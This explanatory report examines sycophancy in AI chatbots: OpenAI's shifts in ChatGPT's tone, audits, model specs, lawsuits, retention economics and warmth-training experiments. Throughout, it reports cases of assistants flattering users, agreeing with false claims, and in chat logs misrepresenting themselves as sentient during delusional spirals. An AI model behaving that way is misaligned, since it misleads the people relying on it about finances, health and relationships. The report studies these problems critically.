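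ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and it was more likely to flatter than to push back. This looks far worse than OpenAI's figure of 5.2%, partly because OpenAI reported a share of replies, while the auditors counted individual behaviours, and one reply can contain several.

The audit also suggests that such figures go out of date quickly. Through the developer API, the August version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, while the October version showed roughly the reverse. A GPT-5 model graded both versions.

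### Protest, and a warmer tone

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, and many users objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users who had lost a working routine from those who felt they had lost a companion. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

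Users complained about more than GPT-5's tone. TechCentral.ie reported that users found the model slower, disliked its short answers and resented tighter limits on the number of prompts, and that some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs. Because OpenAI changed all of this at once, we can't tell from the protest how much users minded losing the flattery in particular.

OpenAI gave in to users within days. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told Reddit users "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and kept the model available to paying customers. OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

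OpenAI then made GPT-5 itself friendlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, users had found the model too cold, and Altman promised they would soon be able to adjust its style. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI is quoted as saying it added "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question", not flattery. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

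Those tests may be accurate about agreement with false claims. But "Good question" is warranted only when the question is good, and a model that uses the phrase more often to sound warm may use it regardless of the question's quality. Many of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues also recognised flattery by stock compliments like this.

### The "Code Orange" message

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. A New York Times report, which Khaleej Times republished, attributes the details to four employees with access to the company's Slack. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

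If the report is accurate, OpenAI's managers saw the safer default as a commercial problem. The report doesn't give the usage data behind that view, and a strong rival product could have drawn users away regardless of ChatGPT's tone. A target of 5% more users also doesn't require flattery. According to Gizmodo, the improvements planned in a leaked "code red" memo from that December included speed, reliability, personalisation and the ability to answer a wider range of questions.

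OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users come back, since that shows ChatGPT is useful. Some users do come back for that reason, but people also return to an assistant because it comforts them.

### What 0.1% of users can show

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It had restored GPT-4o, it explained, because some paying users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming off the model and preferred its conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said it had used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

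The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o among the people who could choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could use the model selection menu. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

The absolute number is uncertain too. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if it meant 0.1% of those, the number would be about 800,000.

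By January, the people still choosing GPT-4o preferred it to successors that OpenAI had deliberately made warmer, and were willing to select it themselves. The figure for these remaining users leaves out people who were satisfied with the warmer models and people who had left for a rival, so it is weak evidence of how many people like an agreeable assistant.

The protests don't settle that question either, because ten thousand upvotes amount to about one for every 80,000 weekly users, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post. The protests do show how strongly some users felt. Some even tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept available to developers, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

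A mild preference for agreement could be common even if strong attachment to GPT-4o was rare. In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering chatbot was the one a small majority most wanted to keep talking to, but they lost nothing when the study ended.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people. Their reactions are a poor guide to what most users want, but a company that ignored them because they are a small share of users could leave many people at risk.

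Users continued to complain about both flattery and a lack of personality. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users thought ChatGPT flattered people as much as ever. Two months later, TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* described complaints about lost personality from people testing a merger of ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. When asked how it was, ChatGPT replied politely in Work mode, while in Chat mode it joked about the AI news and added an emoji. Neither reply was flattering, so a user could miss the chattier one without wanting flattery.

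### Written rules

A company's written rules are meant to limit how far it adapts an assistant to please people. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when the company released its April 2025 update, which flattered them. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) pointed to the spec's "entire section" on sycophancy and found it worrying that OpenAI had released a model with such different goals.

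Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The constitution tells Claude not to flatter users and not to try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. Like the 2025 Model Spec, it rules out white lies. Both documents allow tact, and Anthropic's lets users ask for harsher feedback than Claude normally gives. In the baking case, an assistant following either document could praise the entrepreneur's effort but could not confirm her $19 margin.

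OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the new version rests on five values, including honesty and transparency, human autonomy, and attention to each person's situation. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style instructions, and the model should now adapt its tone to each user's preferences. This could let users choose how warmly or bluntly the model corrects them. But a user who asks for an encouraging tone may also want a favorable assessment, so it becomes more important to distinguish tone from substance.

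### What companies measure

Developers report test results in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model released that September, opens with seven safety findings, none of which concerns sycophancy. It does report that Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18, a related but different problem.

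OpenAI warns in the same card that new scores should generally not be compared with those from older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. GPT-5's 5.2% is therefore not a valid baseline for Astra.

In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in Petri, the company's own automated test. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company that tracked only flattery would miss this second change, even though a wet blanket reply to a sound business plan is also bad feedback.

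The following month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution. That score covers much more than flattery, so it doesn't show how the model responds to a user who is proud of a bad plan.

Each company chooses its own prompts, graders and definition of sycophancy, so the companies' figures can't be used to rank their assistants. Independent researchers can give every model the same prompts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) did this with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using an adapted version of ELEPHANT. One part of the test gives a model both sides of a dispute, each told in the first person, to see whether it favours whoever is speaking.

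The researchers tested each model in its company's app and through the API, and according to the paper's title, the results differed. API scores may therefore not describe the assistant people use in the app.

### Less flattery, more errors

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default tone again on 29 October 2026. It updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for logged-out users and those on the free plan or the cheaper Go plan, to give shorter answers and cut back on excessive flattery. Tom's Guide expected replies to stop opening with "Excellent question!" OpenAI had added "Good question" 14 months earlier to make GPT-5 warmer. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their main model and would see the new Luna only after using up their message allowance.

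Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The updated version's scores on OpenAI's health tests also fell.

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
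| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version's score on MentalHealthBench has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's standard error was similar, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a three-point fall.

These results show that a less flattering assistant isn't automatically more accurate, but they don't show that removing flattery causes errors. OpenAI also shortened the average answer on its health questions by 12%, from 3,361 characters to 2,970, and a shorter answer has less room for qualifications. Infobae also cites the news site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's release note contained no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery.

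### Letting users choose

Because some users want warmth and others want bluntness, OpenAI has increasingly let them choose the assistant's personality. In its first account of the April 2025 failure, OpenAI included more personalisation and user control in its planned fixes. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI said all four met its internal standard for sycophancy. Later versions added styles such as Friendly and Candid, and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

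The manner of a reply can be hard to separate from its content in practice, although in principle these settings change only the manner. A user could choose Friendly and still learn kindly that her delivery costs are wrong. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* in which Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company therefore needs to test whether its assistant still corrects false claims in every style it offers, including combinations of settings.

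Users can also keep a setting after their reason for choosing it has passed. Someone might turn up the warmth during a lonely week and forget about it by the time she asks for a review of her business plan. And users who never choose a setting still get the default, so a company that offers a menu still has to decide how agreeable the default should be.

### What a stored profile does

Memory personalises an assistant without the user having to choose a style. The assistant keeps facts from earlier conversations and uses them later, which saves the user from repeating herself but also gives the assistant more clues about what she would like to hear. OpenAI had found only that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of information about users in a controlled experiment.

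The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to invite flattery and tailored to one of 953 invented people. In the baking case, for example, the entrepreneur might insist that her figures are right because she has spent years in retail. The researchers then gave each message to 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, after different kinds of background information. They used the same grader they had used on preference labels to count inappropriate agreement.

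Placing a one-paragraph profile of the actual user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Without any background, the rate was 34.2% for users who seemed resistant to disagreement, 16.6% for those who seemed moderately open to it and 14.0% for those who seemed very open. With equal numbers of each, the average is about 22%, so the profile raised the rate by roughly a third.

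| Background before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching profile only | +6.97 points |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 points |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversations, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding, no profile | −1.45 points |

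A profile of the wrong person made little difference, so adding a description of somebody doesn't explain the result. But personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from someone else. Talk about a person's life seems to make models somewhat more agreeable in general, and a profile that fits the user has a further effect.

All 14 models became more agreeable with a matching profile, but the increase varied widely. It was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94), so a profile affected the models about as much when a mistake would matter more.

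The effect weakened when about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of conversation separated the profile from the message. The distance may have reduced the profile's influence, and a long conversation with the same person may have made the profile partly redundant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems could summarise profiles differently or withhold them when a task calls for factual correction. For example, the system might leave out the entrepreneur's pride in her project while the assistant checks her arithmetic.

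The profiles were synthetic and the messages were written to provoke agreement, so the 6.97-point increase is not an estimate of memory's effect in everyday use. Some of the increase could also be reasonable. A profile that mentions years of work in retail gives a model some evidence for claims it can't check, but not for an incorrect sum.

### Demands from attorneys general

US state officials have begun to treat flattery as a possible danger to consumers. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about what they called sycophantic and delusional outputs. They asked for safety tests before release and independent audits for such outputs. The letter does not create a legal standard, and one would be hard to apply because the companies measure sycophancy in incompatible ways.

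On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide, she accuses the company of concealing features that make ChatGPT extremely obliging and sycophantic, to keep people, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. OpenAI released its less flattering version of Luna 15 days later, but the timing alone doesn't show that the suit prompted the release.

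These are allegations, and the claim about motive may be the hardest to prove. Internal messages like the reported "Code Orange" could be relevant, but a target for daily users doesn't show that OpenAI meant to reach it through flattery.

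## Whether less flattery costs engagement in the long run

OpenAI made ChatGPT's default tone less flattering, then warmer, then less flattering again, and each change depended on a guess about how flattery affects whether people keep using it. A company that cuts flattery will lose users if flattery keeps people coming back, but gain them if flattery eventually makes people trust the assistant less. Others think the effect is too small to matter much, or that users should decide for themselves. People disagree most about the long run, and little of the evidence covers more than a few weeks.

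### Flattery as a source of use

In their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues argue that users' liking for flattery creates "perverse incentives", because the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement". Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, likewise attributes assistants' tendency to affirm users mostly to commercial competition and users' choices. Noshin and colleagues read posts by ChatGPT users, many of whom believed that OpenAI had made the assistant flattering on purpose to keep them on the platform.

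But the *Science* experiments measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout, though participants were paid to finish.

Chat logs come closer to real use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations. A user who is already absorbed in a conversation may both draw such messages from the chatbot and keep talking. Longer conversations also don't guarantee that users will return. In Chai's trial, the reward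 model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least.

People don't always keep using a friendly chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave some people a daily chat with a companion chatbot and others a daily word game. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people (22%) said they had continued using the chatbot after the study, and only six were still using it. By comparison, 40 of 65 (62%) said they had continued playing the word games. The trial didn't vary how flattering the chatbot was, so it can't show whether a more critical one would have kept fewer users.

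People who choose an AI companion for themselves may behave differently. Among the 439 people who completed both surveys in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), those who used chatbots most intensively at the start also tended to use them more at follow-up. This could reflect a habit growing stronger or a lasting difference between people.

### When errors surface

The economist Zorina Khan argues in *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy* (2026) that flattery undermines trust. If she is right, honesty could increase engagement once users discover the mistakes that flattery led them into, and a short test would miss this.

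A hypothetical example shows how. Suppose a company tests a flattering assistant and an honest one.

| Invented figures | Flattering | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay each week, before anyone notices errors | 90% | 88% |
| Share of those remaining whom noticed errors then drive away | 3% | 0.5% |
| Users who stay each week, after errors | 87.3% | 87.6% |

The last row is the product of the other two, so the flattering assistant keeps 0.90 × 0.97 of its users and the honest one keeps 0.88 × 0.995. A company that ended its A/B test before the errors surfaced would launch the flattering assistant, even though the honest one keeps slightly more users in the end.

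The reversal happens only if errors drive away more than about 2.7% of the flattering assistant's remaining users each week. If people noticed half as many errors, halving both losses, the flattering assistant would stay ahead, 88.7% to 87.8%.

The delay before errors surface also matters. Suppose each assistant starts with 1,000 users and errors begin to surface only after four weeks. By then the flattering assistant has 656 users left and the honest one has 600. From then on the honest assistant loses users a little more slowly, but it needs about 30 more weeks to catch up, and by that time each has only about 11 of its original users. Real users don't leave at a constant rate, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that better long-run retention can come too late to influence a company focused on the next quarter.

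Nobody appears to have published measurements of any of the four numbers in the first two rows. A limited search of research papers found no company data and no 2026 field trial on user retention after a reduction in sycophancy. Companies may hold such data privately. The protests over GPT-5 can't show how reducing flattery alone affects retention, because OpenAI changed more than the tone.

The best argument against the claim that honesty helps engagement in the long run is that many errors never surface. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, notes that participants in the *Science* research couldn't tell flattering replies from objective ones. In his example, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The measured tone gives the user little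 reason to suspect flattery, and later events may never prove the reply wrong. Even when advice visibly fails, users may blame themselves, as many of Bo's students did.

### Two cases from teaching

Research on university teaching has measured how much satisfaction and benefit can differ. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures in Harvard physics courses with classes in which small groups tried each problem before the instructor explained it. The 149 students had one class of each kind, in random order, with the same handouts and solutions.

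Students felt they had learned less after the active class than after the lecture, by 0.56 standard deviations, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a 12-question test. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active class disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took their struggle with a problem as a sign that they were learning badly. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately.

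Other studies give mixed evidence on how general this is. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-style classes. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more in the active sessions, possibly because more advanced students are better judges. Experienced AI users might similarly mind correction less in subjects they know.

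In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) estimated how much each introductory calculus professor raised students' grades in that course and the same students' grades in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. They used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors and requires them to take later courses that build on earlier ones. All introductory calculus classes followed the same syllabus and took the same exam, which the professors marked jointly.

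Professors whose students did well in introductory calculus tended to get better student ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match), but those whose students did well later tended to get worse ones (−0.31). The professor who ranked last on later grades ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh on calculus grades. The differences between professors were small. A professor who was one standard deviation better raised grades by about 5% of a standard deviation. Carrell and West suspect that some professors taught closer to the exam, but they couldn't confirm it.

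In the calculus study, ratings and grades in the same course were both poor guides to how students did later. An AI company that replaced thumbs-up counts with a test of whether users finish today's task could still choose the assistant that helps them less over a year. Students also had little chance to connect trouble in an engineering course with a calculus teacher they had liked.

The studies show that people can prefer what helps them less. But neither study involved flattery, and Academy students couldn't choose their professors, so the studies don't show whether people would eventually leave the less helpful option.

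### Whether there is much to lose

All this matters less if cutting flattery barely reduces engagement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) suggest in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that existing assistants may already be near users' "bliss point", the level of validation users like best.

In one study, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making some of the decisions, they talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot that had either ordinary instructions or extra instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning.

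The ordinary chatbot was already flattering. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the participant's leaning than one that didn't. For the chatbot with extra instructions, the difference was 59 points. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these were about as flattering as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were not clearly more flattering than older ones.

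After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later decision. For about 1% of participants, the researchers carried out one of these choices, which gave everyone some reason to answer seriously. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Fewer people wanted it again, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10).

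These results count against the idea that companies gain by adding ever more flattery. They are weaker evidence about removing it, because no chatbot in the experiment was less flattering than the ordinary one. If users like the present level best, changing it in either direction will lower approval. Other experiments are consistent with this. Naveed and Fain's objective persona received less approval than the default one, and a majority in the choice study preferred a flattering chatbot to one with all validation removed.

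Approval tends to change little near the level of flattery users like best. If, for illustration, one small step away from that level lowered weekly retention by 0.1 percentage points and the loss grew with the square of the distance, two steps would lower retention by 0.4 points and five by 2.5. On those assumptions, a company could remove the most obvious flattery with almost no loss of retention, and would lose many more users only if it made the assistant blunt.

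The level of flattery people prefer probably varies by subject. Many of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment paid real money, and an assistant that only encourages people is little help in choosing an investment. Someone describing a divorce may want more reassurance. Participants also gave their ratings minutes after each conversation, so the level they liked best may not be the one that keeps them using an assistant for a year.

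### Measuring what users learn

Google's search advertising team faced a similar problem. Showing more ads brings in more money today, but poor ones can teach people to ignore ads altogether. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team measured this slow change.

Simply running an A/B test for months doesn't work well. A group that sees more advertisements clicks differently because of what is on the page that day, and this immediate effect is much larger than any change in habits. It also shifts with the seasons and with other updates. The team therefore added a further stage:

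1. They randomly put users in two groups and checked that the groups behaved alike when both saw the same advertisements.
2. They showed the groups different advertisements, usually for about three months.
3. They then showed both groups the same advertisements again.

In the last stage, all the groups see the same page. If one group still clicks less, its earlier experience must have changed its habits.

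This design produces no result until the end, so the team ran a second experiment alongside it. Each day they picked a new random set of users to see the changed advertisements for that day only. The long-term group saw the same advertisements that day, so the difference between the two groups showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. A short test therefore understates the eventual change. If half of that change appeared within 30 days, for example, a two-week test would catch about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

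Hohnhold and colleagues at Google found strong long-run effects on phones, and the company cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years. They report that this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures and are describing their own employer's work.

An AI company could borrow the design by giving one group a flattering assistant and another an honest one for three months, then giving both groups the same assistant and comparing how many people return and how much they rely on it. The company would need to count everyone it assigned at the start, including those who quit. Otherwise, if disappointed users left one version, the people who remained would make its users look loyal.

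However, assistants would be harder to test than advertisements. People who have used a flattering assistant for three months may find the shared assistant cold, and this reaction could hide any distrust they had learned. An assistant with memory would also respond differently to the two groups because it would draw on different past conversations.

Another option is a holdout group, a small set of users who don't receive a company's changes for a long time. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used an existing Facebook holdout group to study the effects of advertising over nine years. A holdout group for an AI product would capture both users who quit and those who change their habits, but the company would need a clear record of which changes to the assistant affected flattery.

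### Letting adults choose

Even if flattery harms some users, it may not be a company's place to remove it. People choose friends and newspapers that suit them, and an adult could reasonably want an assistant that supports her. This argument seems to appear more often in products and user forums than in research. Companies act on it when they offer a choice of personalities, and some Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues defended affirmation because it had helped them.

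The decision experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann gives the argument some support, because people who talked to a flattering chatbot did not simply follow their first instinct. The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chatbot, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart, but even the more flattering version didn't do that. This suggests that adults can get useful information from an adviser who tends to agree with them.

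Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a range of styles is unlikely to be enough. A majority in their study picked the flattering chatbot after trying all three. This result alone won't persuade someone who objects to paternalism, since people who try the alternatives and still prefer one have chosen freely. Answering that objection requires evidence that people couldn't see what they were giving up.

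In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They found that a flattering chatbot could still lead these users to become confident in false beliefs. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that warning the simulated users did not eliminate this effect.

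UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, describes the researchers' analogy to a prosecutor who presents selected evidence to a judge. This can work even on a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, as an invented example shows. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

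The analogy partly supports letting users choose freely. The judge would make 30 mistakes if she acquitted everyone without an investigation, and she also makes 30 with one. Similarly, a user who fully understood the flattery would be no worse off on average than with no advice, though worse off than with an honest adviser, but real users seldom understand it that well.

Letting users choose an agreeable assistant also doesn't protect the other people affected. Someone may accept the risk of bad advice about her own savings, but her husband hasn't agreed to an assistant that takes her side when they quarrel.

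### Who pays for the assistant

A company's commercial incentive to build a flattering assistant depends on how it makes money. Little public data compares this incentive across business models, so what follows is mostly reasoning about incentives.

A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in the same revenue whether she sends ten messages or a thousand, but a thousand cost more to answer. A subscription company therefore wants renewals rather than long conversations. It benefits if the entrepreneur gets a correct answer about her delivery costs on the first try and remembers that when her next payment is due. But people also renew because they are attached to an assistant, as paying users showed when they fought to keep GPT-4o.

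Advertising rewards time more directly, since a longer conversation leaves room for more advertisements. Even so, the interests of advertisers and users can diverge. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, call engagement and revenue "critical, yet often conflicting objectives". Google's experience suggests that a company that looks far enough ahead may protect users' trust out of self-interest. That worked because Google could measure what it was losing. A company that can't measure lost trust in its assistant has less reason to worry about it.

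When an employer buys an assistant for its staff, the buyer isn't the one being flattered. The employer can test the product before signing and later sees its errors in forecasts, contracts and code. This gives the seller the strongest reason to make the assistant honest, unless the employer judges it by a staff satisfaction survey. A business that provides an assistant to its own customers has mixed interests. A shop may be happy for the assistant to praise a customer's taste, but won't want it to give in when she demands a refund she isn't owed.

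Companion apps have the least to gain from honesty. Their users pay largely to feel understood, and making people feel understood is what flattering chatbots did best in the experiments. Little that a companion tells them will be tested by a practical result such as a courier bill. If errors rarely surface, the second row of the retention table shrinks towards zero for both assistants, and the flattering one keeps its lead.

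### One honest firm among flatterers

A company that reduces flattery risks losing users if its rivals don't do the same. Users can try a more agreeable assistant the same day, but the errors in its answers that might bring them back take weeks or months to appear. The company may also struggle to get credit for the change, because customers can't compare the sycophancy scores that companies produce themselves.

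But a lone honest firm may also find customers no other firm serves. If a whole market split as people did in the choice study, about 55% of users would prefer the flattering style, and 25% and 20% would prefer the other two. An honest firm with one flattering rival would have the smaller share, at most 45% of users. If it had three flattering rivals that split the majority evenly, each rival would have about 18%, and the honest firm would have at least 20% even if it appealed only to the smallest group.

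A few minutes' chat about a personal problem is weak evidence of how people choose a product, and many people stay with whatever assistant came with their phone or job. The calculation suggests only that not every company has to flatter users, even if most users prefer it. If every company cut flattery at once, through a shared standard or a legal requirement, none would lose users to a more flattering rival, though people might use assistants somewhat less.

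## Ways to give honest feedback that people accept

Companies would have less to lose by cutting flattery if users took honest feedback well. Researchers have tried changing how the assistant talks to users, when users rate it and how they ask for feedback. Few measured both how honest the feedback was and how much people liked it.

| What changes | Measure of honesty or benefit | Measure of user approval |
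|---|---|---|
| The model, trained to sound warm | Errors on factual questions | Perceived warmth only |
| A note attached to a teacher's criticism | Revisions (the criticism itself did not change) | Trust in school |
| The timing of the ratings used in training | Whether shoppers bought a suitable product | Satisfaction before and after learning the outcome |
| The user's wording | Agreement with the user | None |
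| The assistant's instructions, set to be critical | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, satisfaction and trust, on a different task |

### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to sound friendly may also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies.

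The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training added 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9). When the user also stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user sounded sad but stated no belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

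Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with style, so the researchers ran several checks:

- On tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points.
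- Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals.
- Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect, although one model's performance fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

The cold models suggest that the training process itself did not cause the errors. The warm style combined validating language with empathy and informality, so it is less clear which of these did. A model that learns to validate users' feelings may also start agreeing with their factual claims. The experiment therefore can't show that a friendly tone without validation causes errors.

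Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting others when they want to be kind, so a model that learns kindness from human text also learns to avoid disagreement. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. The researchers leave open whether either approach would work.

### A note that changes how people read criticism

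Another approach changes how people interpret criticism without changing the criticism itself. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* with 44 American pupils aged 12 and 13, half of them Black and half White. Each pupil wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers, all White, criticised the drafts as they normally would. The researchers then attached one of two notes the teacher had handwritten in advance. One said the teacher was giving the comments because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said they were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers didn't know which pupil got which note.

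Among Black pupils, 64% of those who received the encouraging note revised their essay, compared with 27% of the others. Among White pupils, the figures were 82% and 64%, a difference that was not significant. These percentages correspond to groups of 11, so seven Black pupils revised with the note and three without it.

A second experiment, with 44 new pupils, required everyone to revise. Pupils who got the encouraging note made about twice as many of the corrections their teacher had asked for (4.9 against 2.6). Black pupils who got it also wrote better second drafts, scoring 11.5 out of 15 against 9.3. Independent graders who didn't know which note a pupil had received also found an improvement.

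Yeager and colleagues think the note worked by restoring trust. A pupil who suspects a teacher of prejudice can take criticism as proof of it, and the note gives the pupil a better explanation for the criticism. The effect was indeed concentrated among Black pupils who had mistrusted the school beforehand. In earlier laboratory work they describe, opening with praise did not help Black students take criticism better, which counts against the common habit of putting a compliment before bad news. Mentioning high standards without confidence in the student, or confidence without high standards, did not help either.

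*Wise Feedback and Trust in Higher Education* reports a failed attempt to repeat the result with 94 undergraduates. These students trusted their instructor and university from the start, so there may have been little distrust for a note to reduce. The original experiments may also have overstated the effect because they were so small.

An assistant shouldn't simply copy the note. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with B and C averages, partly because a teacher's confidence would have sounded insincere to a pupil who was failing. An assistant that has seen one spreadsheet has even less reason to say that the baking entrepreneur can meet a high standard, so telling her so would be flattery. The assistant could instead explain why it is raising the problem and point to something in her plan that suggests she can fix it.

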